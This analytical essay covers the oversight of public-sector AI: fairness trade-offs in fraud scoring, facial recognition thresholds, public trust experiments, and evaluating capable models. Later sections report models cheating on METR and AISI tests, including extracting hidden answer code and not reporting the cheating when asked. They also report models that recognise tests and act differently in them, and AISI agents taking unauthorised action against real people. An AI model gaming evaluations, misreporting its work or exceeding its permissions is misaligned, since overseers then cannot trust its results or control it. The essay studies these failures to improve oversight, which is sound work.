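British police faced a similar choice with software that searches for faces in the Police National Database. The Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* explains that the department had commissioned independent tests of the software. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested wrong matches more often for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs ordered a higher threshold for suggesting a match, which greatly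 reduced the bias. They reversed the order a month later because forces complained about getting fewer leads.

The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56 to 14 per cent, according to the news site DESIblitz, citing the Guardian. The drop doesn't measure how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches were wrong. To weigh the two settings properly, the police chiefs would have needed to know how many correct matches each produced.

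The data protection regulator had no chance to object. Its deputy commissioner said in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that the office had only just heard of the bias, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police. At least one force now explains the trade-off to the public. Essex Police's *LFR understanding the results* (2026), a guide to its live facial recognition cameras, states that with a higher threshold the cameras find fewer wanted people but wrongly identify fewer passers-by, and that changing the threshold can affect the disparity between groups.

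Choosing what a model predicts involves a similar judgement. Amsterdam's abandoned welfare model, Smart Check, labelled applications "research-worthy" or not, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city trained it on 3,400 past investigations. Such investigations could end in a rejection or merely a request to correct the paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance and hadn't applied. That system could use much of the same data for a quite different purpose.

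Fairness measures also conflict with one another. Amsterdam wanted honest applicants from different groups to face wrongful investigation at similar rates. Suppose the benefits agency adopts this definition and has two groups of 50,000 claimants, with 1,500 frauds in group A and 500 in group B. When the agency flags 5,000 claims, the score catches 60 per cent of the fraud in each group and wrongly flags 3.9 per cent of the honest people in each, which meets the definition. But about 68 per cent of the flagged people in group A are honest, compared with 86 per cent in group B. Someone in group B could reasonably complain that the agency stops payments to people in her group on much weaker evidence.

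The agency can't fix this by adjusting the threshold without giving up something else. For any group,

wrongful-flag rate = *r* × [*f* ÷ (1 − *f*)] × [(1 − *v*) ÷ *v*]

where *r* is the share of fraud caught, *f* is the group's fraud rate, and *v* is the share of flagged claims that are fraudulent. If *f* differs between two groups and the agency makes *r* and *v* equal, the wrongful-flag rates must differ, unless the system makes no wrongful flags at all. Someone has to decide which inequality matters least.

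Someone also has to decide which groups to compare. De Zwart warned Amsterdam that correcting the model for migrants in general might leave migrant women worse off. Reporters later found that the model wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, a comparison the city had never made. Other public bodies made no comparisons at all, and so accepted whatever disparity their models produced. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never tested whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

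### Who should set the limit?

More evidence can better inform these choices, but as *Trustworthy AI and Democracy* points out, it can't determine which trade-offs are legitimate. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that experts now make many such choices in "subpolitics", meaning politics inside a closed circle such as a standards body or a profession. These circles settle disagreements by their own methods and leave out most of the people the result will affect.

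The supplier is the worst candidate to set the threshold for the fraud score. It knows the model best and can calculate the effects of each threshold, but it doesn't answer to voters and may know little about what happens to a claimant whose payment stops. The agency understands the claims and can adjust the threshold quickly when circumstances change. However, it gets credit for the fraud it finds, while honest claimants suffer most of the harm from its mistakes.

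A legislature has the best claim to decide how much hardship the state may impose to catch fraud. But it can't set a threshold for every system, and it may hear of a system too late. Amsterdam's city council learned of Smart Check after years of development, in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a council member, felt that officials were informing the council rather than asking it. She thought politicians still had to answer questions such as what counts as bias and when profiling is justified.

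Amsterdam consulted a panel that represented welfare recipients, the 15-member Participation Council. Its objections led the city to drop age and some other variables from the model. But in March 2022 the panel asked the city to stop the experiment. It wrote that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on everyone was disproportionate. The city still tried the model on real applicants. The panel could influence how the model worked, but not whether the city tried it, which its members cared about most.

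Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants citizens' assemblies to be able to consider how much error is acceptable. He accepts that assemblies are expensive and shouldn't guide every technical decision. They need a legal mandate, and they need to hear from competing experts, because an assembly that hears from only one set of experts may adopt their view.

An assembly chosen at random might also misjudge what benefit claimants want. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked people to imagine an AI program that decides benefit applications faster than a public servant but wrongly rejects more of them. On average, Americans accepted 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved, and Britons accepted 5. The American scenario started from an eight-week wait and the British one from a four-week wait, so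 both groups accepted roughly 0.2 percentage points more error for each 1 per cent cut in waiting time. Answers may therefore depend on how the question describes the delay, so an agency can't take an acceptable error rate directly from a survey.

In both the US and the UK, benefit claimants were less willing than other people to let the AI decide, by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 6.4 points in the US and 4.2 in the UK, even though the British participants could earn money for accurate guesses. British claimants predicted non-claimants' answers almost exactly, but American claimants were off by 4.8 points. There was no credible evidence that knowing a claimant improved people's predictions.

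The gaps are small, but only a fifth of the representative American sample claimed benefits, so a national average would mostly reflect the views of people the system will never score. In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave accuracy slightly less weight than non-claimants did, and speed about half as much. So claimants' reluctance isn't simply a greater fear of errors, and an agency would have to ask them what else worries them.

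The work could reasonably be divided according to what each body can do. The supplier would calculate the results of several thresholds, and the agency would check them on its own claims. A panel with enough seats for claimants would then advise on how much harm each kind of error does. The legislature would set a limit, such as at most two honest people flagged for every fraud caught. Flagging 2,000 claims would meet this limit, at 1.5 honest people per fraud, but flagging 5,000 would exceed it, at 3.2. The agency could adjust the threshold as claims change, as long as it stayed within the limit and published the ratio.

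### How Britons reacted to AI in government

Citizens who don't sit on panels also react to how their government uses AI. In a 2025 experiment, Wuttke and colleagues tested whether people trust government less when they hear that officials can't assess an AI system, can't do without it or can't be challenged over its decisions. They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, recruited 1,201 people in the UK from an online survey panel and analysed the answers of 1,198. The sample resembled the population in age, sex and political affiliation.

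Each participant read three descriptions of government work, one each on tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each topic, the researchers randomly chose one of five versions:

- **Human:** officials do the work slowly and sometimes inconsistently. In the bail version, judges decide.
- **AI benefits:** an AI system makes the work faster and more consistent.
- **Dependency:** the AI benefits text, plus a warning that people have lost the skill to check the system or work without it.
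- **Contestability:** the AI benefits text, plus a warning that challenging a decision is slow and difficult and that humans rarely review one properly.
- **Assessability:** the AI benefits text, plus a warning that nobody outside the supplier knows how the system decides and that the supplier refuses to explain.

After each description, participants rated their agreement with two statements about trusting the government and two about losing control, such as "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". The table gives the average results on a scale from 1 to 7.

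| Version | Trust in government | Sense of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI benefits | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Dependency | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| Contestability | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| Assessability | 2.7 | 5.4 |

The favourable description of AI raised trust by half a point but also made people feel they had less control. Each warning cancelled that gain and pushed trust about half a point below its level for the human version. The sense of lost control was about 1.3 points higher than with the human version, or nearly 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect for a few sentences. Between 66 and 71 per cent of people who read a warning wanted the government to use less AI. Wuttke and colleagues describe a risk of "failure by success", in which efficient systems spread until the public notices what it has given up.

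The results for welfare were weaker. The warnings about dependency and contestability lowered trust by 0.24 and 0.20 points, which could be due to chance. The warning about assessability had a clearer effect, lowering trust by 0.40 points. The favourable description's effect on the sense of control was also uncertain for welfare, although the paper calls it robust across all three topics.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion about assessability than its labels suggest. Its assessability warning combined a secretive supplier, suspected bias, unexplained decisions and a system that could not be independently checked, so it is impossible to tell which part people disliked. The three warnings had very similar effects overall, so people may have been reacting to bad news in general. No version described an agency that had tested its system thoroughly and published the results, so although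 the experiment shows that people dislike hearing that a system can't be checked, it doesn't show that good checking would win them over.

The participants were also reacting to imaginary systems minutes after reading about them. People who deal with a real agency for years may care more about whether their payments arrive.

### Can visible oversight win trust it hasn't earned?

Other experiments told participants about safeguards instead of dangers, with mixed results. *Algorithmic governance* surveyed 842 senior public administrators and 3,245 citizens in Finland about the use of algorithms in child protection. Making the algorithm transparent and leaving discretion to a human both made decisions seem more legitimate. But Dong and colleagues told some British participants that rejected claimants could appeal to a public servant. The participants believed this, yet it had no significant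 effect on their willingness to let AI decide. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment in which general information about ethical AI hardly changed people's trust. Their existing views of government and privacy mattered more.

Warnings may affect people more than reassurances do, or people may respond to specific safeguards and ignore general promises. The studies differ too much in their countries, tasks and questions to settle this.

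None of the participants could check whether a safeguard worked. They judged only perceived assessability, or whether it seemed that someone could find out if the system was failing. Actual assessability may be quite different, even with the safeguard that reassured the Finns. In the experiments in *Human-AI interactions in public sector decision making*, people overrode an algorithm's advice when other evidence contradicted it, but followed it selectively when it matched ethnic stereotypes. A human with discretion may make a decision look more legitimate while adding their own bias.

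British police use of facial recognition shows the same gap outside an experiment. In Home Office research in 2025, 64 per cent of the public supported police use of the technology and 11 per cent opposed it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. In its consultation, *Law enforcement use of biometrics facial recognition*, the Home Office described this support as depending on the necessary safeguards. Yet for most of that year, the data protection regulator did not know about a bias that police chiefs had known about since 2024. Anyone who supported the technology because they assumed the regulator was watching for bias had too much confidence in the oversight.

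Consultation can also give a misleading impression. A summary of Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) presents Smart Check as work with a citizen panel that "provided valuable input". The panel's comments did change the model, but a reader of the summary would not learn that the panel had asked the city to stop.

Honest testing can reduce trust in an institution. Amsterdam measured the errors of both its model and its caseworkers. When the pilot showed that the model was biased, the official in charge said he would have found it very difficult to justify continuing. The city went back to using caseworkers alone, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. British participants in Dong and colleagues' study also slightly preferred a public servant to an AI program that was just as fast and accurate. An agency that publishes its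 AI system's error rate may therefore face criticism that it would avoid by keeping an equally bad, unmeasured human process.

Researchers could test whether the appearance of oversight is enough to win people's trust. They could tell randomly chosen people that independent experts had audited the benefits agency's fraud score, then show some good results, some bad results and some no results. If people who saw no results trusted the agency as much as those who saw good ones, an agency with a bad audit would gain the most trust by announcing the audit and withholding the findings. The sample should include enough benefit claimants to report their answers separately.

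## Can institutions assess systems more capable than their own experts?

An audit deserves trust only if the auditors can tell right answers from wrong ones. The benefits agency's investigators can do this for the fraud score by reading the file. But the agency might later buy a system that handles questions of benefit law, accounting and fraud better than any of the agency's staff. They would then have to check work they couldn't have done themselves.

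In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government assume that overseers and those they oversee have roughly equal cognitive abilities. Nobody had to state this assumption while both were human. Central bankers, for example, know more about monetary policy than the legislators who supervise them, but legislators can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's governor with help from staff economists, and appoint someone else. These checks work separately, so legislators can still replace a governor who explains decisions badly. Rost expects the checks to all weaken together if an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, because each check depends on the overseers' ability to judge the system's performance for themselves.

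Rost also distinguishes reasoning that nobody can yet read from reasoning that no human could follow even with full access. Better research tools might solve the first problem but not the second.

This argument concerns an imaginary superintelligent authority, and a critic could say that its definitions guarantee its conclusion. If legitimate rule requires reasons that people can understand, a ruler defined as beyond human understanding can't be legitimate. Rost replies that the same criteria give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the criteria can distinguish between human institutions, but it doesn't really answer the objection about superintelligence.

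### Six arrangements compared

Rost rated six existing arrangements on six dimensions to see whether the strain is already visible. Legitimacy means that the people affected could accept the reasons for decisions. For accountability, Rost used Bovens's three conditions. Corrigibility means that an outsider can correct or stop the system, and non-domination means that the people affected can effectively challenge it. Subsidiarity means that the right level of government decides, and resilience means that oversight would survive the failure of one part.

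The four ratings, from best to worst, are strong, adequate, strained and failing. An adequate arrangement may have minor gaps, while a strained one has gaps it can't close without reform.

| Arrangement | Legitimacy | Accountability | Corrigibility | Non-domination | Subsidiarity | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores in US sentencing | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
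| US regulation of AI medical devices | Adequate | Strong | Strong | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| EU AI Act | Strained | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Adequate | Adequate |
| International nuclear inspections | Adequate | Strong | Strained | Strained | Strong | Adequate |
| Model testing by the UK AI Security Institute | Strained | Adequate | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |
| AI companies' voluntary safety commitments | Failing | Failing | Strained | Failing | Strained | Failing |

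The rows run from the smallest gap in capability between system and overseer to the largest, except that the nuclear inspections are there only as a model that people have proposed for AI. Rost extends Burrell's sources of opacity and finds that a different one dominates in each row:

- **Sentencing scores** are trade secrets. A legislature could cure this by ordering disclosure.
- **Medical devices** are numerous. Reviewers can understand each of the more than 1,250 authorised devices, but may lack time to keep up with all of them.
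- **The EU act** leaves standards bodies to turn words such as "fairness" into technical specifications. Opening up that process would help in part.
- **Nuclear inspectors** can count centrifuges, but nobody can count an AI system's abilities. A test can prove that a model can do something, but not that it can't.
- **Advanced models** can affect their own evaluation. Some recognise tests and act differently in them, so even full access may not settle how a model will behave elsewhere.
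- **Voluntary commitments** let a company write the rules, run the tests and interpret the results. Disclosure doesn't help much if no outsider has the power to respond.

Rost concludes that legitimacy and non-domination come under strain more consistently than corrigibility and resilience. The proposed reason is that a regulator can switch off a system without understanding it, but people can't accept or contest reasons they don't understand.

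The ratings only weakly support this. Non-domination is strained or failing in five of the six arrangements and legitimacy in four, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience, so the differences are only one or two arrangements. Rost, the only rater, also devised the framework and describes three of the 36 ratings as borderline.

A larger problem, which Rost also acknowledges, is that the most capable systems have the newest and weakest institutions. The UK institute fails on corrigibility because developers give it access voluntarily, and a new law could change that without adding any expertise. Without the voluntary commitments and the nuclear inspections, the numbers of strained or failing ratings are three, one, three and four, which is not much of a trend. Ordering the institutions by age would fit about as well. Rost therefore offers the patterns as hypotheses for other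 raters to test.

One of these hypotheses is useful to the benefits agency. Rost suggests that disclosure stops working when a system responds to oversight, however capable it is. A powerful climate model would then be easier to oversee than a weaker system that adapts to its examiners. If this is right, the agency could keep assessing its fraud score even if the score became better than every investigator, because it doesn't adapt to the people checking it. (Its supplier might.)

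### How people judge experts who know more

Few hospital managers could perform heart surgery, but they can find out how many of a surgeon's patients survive. Institutions can judge an AI system by its outcomes equally well when those outcomes arrive soon and people less capable than the system can recognise them. The fraud score meets both conditions.

Outcomes become a less reliable way to assess a system when it is better than the people who establish the right answer. Suppose a new model flags 5,000 claims, of which 1,500 are fraudulent, but 300 of the frauds are so well disguised that investigators clear them. The agency would count 1,200 frauds, or 24 per cent, the same as with the old score. The true figure is 30 per cent, but the agency would see no improvement because it would count the 300 disguised frauds as false alarms.

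The agency could discover this by giving forensic accountants several weeks and full bank records for a random sample of the cleared files. They wouldn't have to be as good as the model at spotting fraud from a claim form, because they'd have more time and evidence.

Some outcomes arrive too late or have too many causes to show whether a system's advice was good. If an AI system recommended a pension reform, the reform's effects might take 30 years to appear, and nobody could observe the same country without it. Rost adds that a very capable system might change the conditions that determine its results and influence the measures people use to judge it.

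Track records have a different weakness. A surgeon's past results are evidence about the person who will perform the next operation, but a supplier can replace a model overnight. Results from 10,000 routine files are also little help in predicting how a model will handle an unusual claim. Rost objects that the track records of the most advanced models come largely from tests that the models can learn to game. This objection applies less to a tool that an agency has used on real files for a year, provided someone has checked the results.

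People also rely on rival experts. Rost draws on the philosopher John Hardwig, who argued in 1985 that trusting experts is rational because their peers question them and disagree in public. Rost also draws on another philosopher, Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 2001 that a layperson choosing between experts should consider how they fare in argument, whether other experts agree, how often they have been right and whether they have a conflict of interest. Rost thinks these tests lose their meaning for the most advanced AI because it has no community of peers.

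That seems overstated for now, because leading models have close competitors. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in 2026 that two openly available models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The benefits agency could give the same difficult file to models from three developers and have officials examine it wherever the answers differ, since at least one model must be wrong. Agreement doesn't show as much, because the models may have learned the same mistake from the same sources.

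Some work is much easier to check than to do. Suppose an AI agent reports that an employer named in 60 claims has never existed. Finding this among 100,000 claims might have taken investigators months, but an official can confirm it in the company register in five minutes. The agency should therefore ask the agent to cite the page or record that supports each finding, so that a less able person can verify it.

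This works only for the problems the agent found. An official can confirm all 40 problems on a list without learning whether the agent missed others. The system may also be able to pass a check that takes little effort without doing the work.

### One model, three estimates

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its time horizon estimate for the model depended on how METR counted such attempts.

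| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, though the model and the tasks are the same. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest estimate would put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

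None of the three rules is clearly right, because a student who copies an answer may or may not have been able to work it out. Counting copied answers as failures can underestimate the student's ability, and counting them as successes can overestimate it. Leaving them out removes some of the hardest questions, and METR had few of those. When METR described its suite in January 2026, only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more.

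An agency that wants to know whether a model can do honest work should probably use the strictest rule. But METR also wanted to know whether the model could fully automate AI research, and underestimating that ability could be dangerous. METR considered none of the figures robust so, though independent, it had to rely partly on other test scores from OpenAI, the model's supplier. From those scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, it judged that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

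OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication. METR said the review was meant to protect confidential information and had not led it to change any of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It would worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, since that model might only have learned to avoid detection. A clean result is less informative when the test is worse at finding faults. Suppose one model in five has a dangerous fault and the test never raises a false alarm. If the test catches nine faults in ten, a clean result reduces the chance of a fault from 20 per cent to about 2. If it catches only one in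 ten, the chance is still about 18 per cent.

### What a state institute can test

AISI has far more expertise and access than a benefits agency. The UK government says AISI tests leading models before and after release. Its work covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological dangers, persuasion and the strength of developers' safeguards. In 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly found that Kimi K3 was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

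Some developers let AISI switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so testers can learn what a model could do for a skilled attacker who got past the filters. But AISI points out that tests run with the filters off and full internet access don't reflect what the public can use. An agency choosing a summarising tool needs to know how it performs with the filters on, since they might block it from summarising a claimant's account of domestic violence.

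Testing of this kind is also risky. In July 2026, AI agents in a routine AISI cyber test took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI discovered this when security monitoring flagged data leaving one of its test systems. Few agencies could run such tests safely, and most have no need to.

Asking a model whether it followed the rules is no substitute for monitoring. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, which covered five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. CyberScoop quotes AISI as finding that the models "did not reliably report this behavior when asked". Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

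Other tests can underestimate a model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers may give a model less computing time, fewer attempts or weaker tools than its eventual users will. AISI found that raising the computing limits in its own tests changed both the measured ability of AI agents and the apparent speed of progress. Most tests examine one model at a time, although an office may connect several, and few tests involve a representative group of users.

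Test designers may also measure the wrong skills. Dave and colleagues built this problem into their simulated market, where benchmarks gave more weight to reasoning and coding than the simulated users needed. A company that followed the scores would have improved the wrong skills. The researchers based this mismatch on benchmarks from 2023, so the simulation illustrates the danger but doesn't show how large the mismatch is now.

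AISI therefore can't do the director's job. It might establish that a model could help someone attack a computer network, but it doesn't test whether the same model leaves decisive facts out of benefit files. It also can't order a developer to hand over a model, change it or delay its release.

Tests before release are only one part of oversight. *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues based partly on 25 expert interviews, treats monitoring during use and investigating incidents as separate tasks. The benefits agency is better placed than AISI to do both for its own tools, because it has the files and logs and receives claimants' complaints.

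### AI systems as assessors

An agency with too few experts could have one AI system check another. Rost suggests that several advanced systems with different objectives might restrain one another, which would also avoid dependence on a single system. On a smaller scale, the benefits agency could use a language model to read all 10,000 summaries its tool produced in a month and mark those that omit a decisive fact, a job it could never afford to have people do.

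How much a second AI assessor adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose 400 of the 10,000 summaries are faulty and each of two assessors misses 10 per cent of the faults. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 1 per cent, or 4 faults. In general, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *c* × *m*(1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share each one misses and *c* is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated mistakes to 1 for identical ones. If *c* is 0.5, both miss 5.5 per cent, or 22 faults. If *c* is 1, they miss 40, and the second assessor was a waste of money.

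The same problem can arise between the assessor and the summarising tool. If both come from the same developer, and the tool overlooked a handwritten note because it couldn't read it, the assessor may not be able to read it either. It would then approve the summaries that most need correcting. Choosing an assessor from another developer should help, but developers train their models on much of the same text, so the agency would have to measure the overlap.

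An institution can check the assessor by having people read a random sample of summaries in full, including some that the assessor approved. Suppose the assessor marks 300 of 10,000 summaries as faulty. Officials then read 500 at random, without seeing the assessor's verdicts, and find 20 faulty. The assessor had marked only 10 of those 20, along with 4 sound summaries. It therefore missed half the faulty summaries in the sample, although it may have done much better on examples invented for a demonstration.

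The agency can still use the assessor's verdicts. In the sample, people found faults in 4 per cent of the summaries and the assessor found them in 2.8 per cent. Adding this 1.2-point difference to the assessor's overall rate of 3 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 4.2 per cent. But the margin of error falls only to about 1.4 points, from about 1.7 using the officials' sample alone. The agency could have got the same precision without the assessor by having people read about 680 summaries.

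A more accurate assessor would save more work, but even this one found some faulty summaries that people would never have opened. Caseworkers can correct those files, which may justify the assessor's cost. AISI has published a statistical method for measuring how reliable such AI judges are.

The correction works only if people can eventually establish the right answer. For a summary, they can do this by reading the whole file. If two AI systems agree about the effects a pension reform will have in 30 years, officials know little more than that the systems agree. Rost suggests confining any AI authority to areas where people can assess its outcomes. The benefits agency could apply the same limit to purchases, by letting an AI system choose and summarise files but not decide questions whose answers its staff could not check afterwards.
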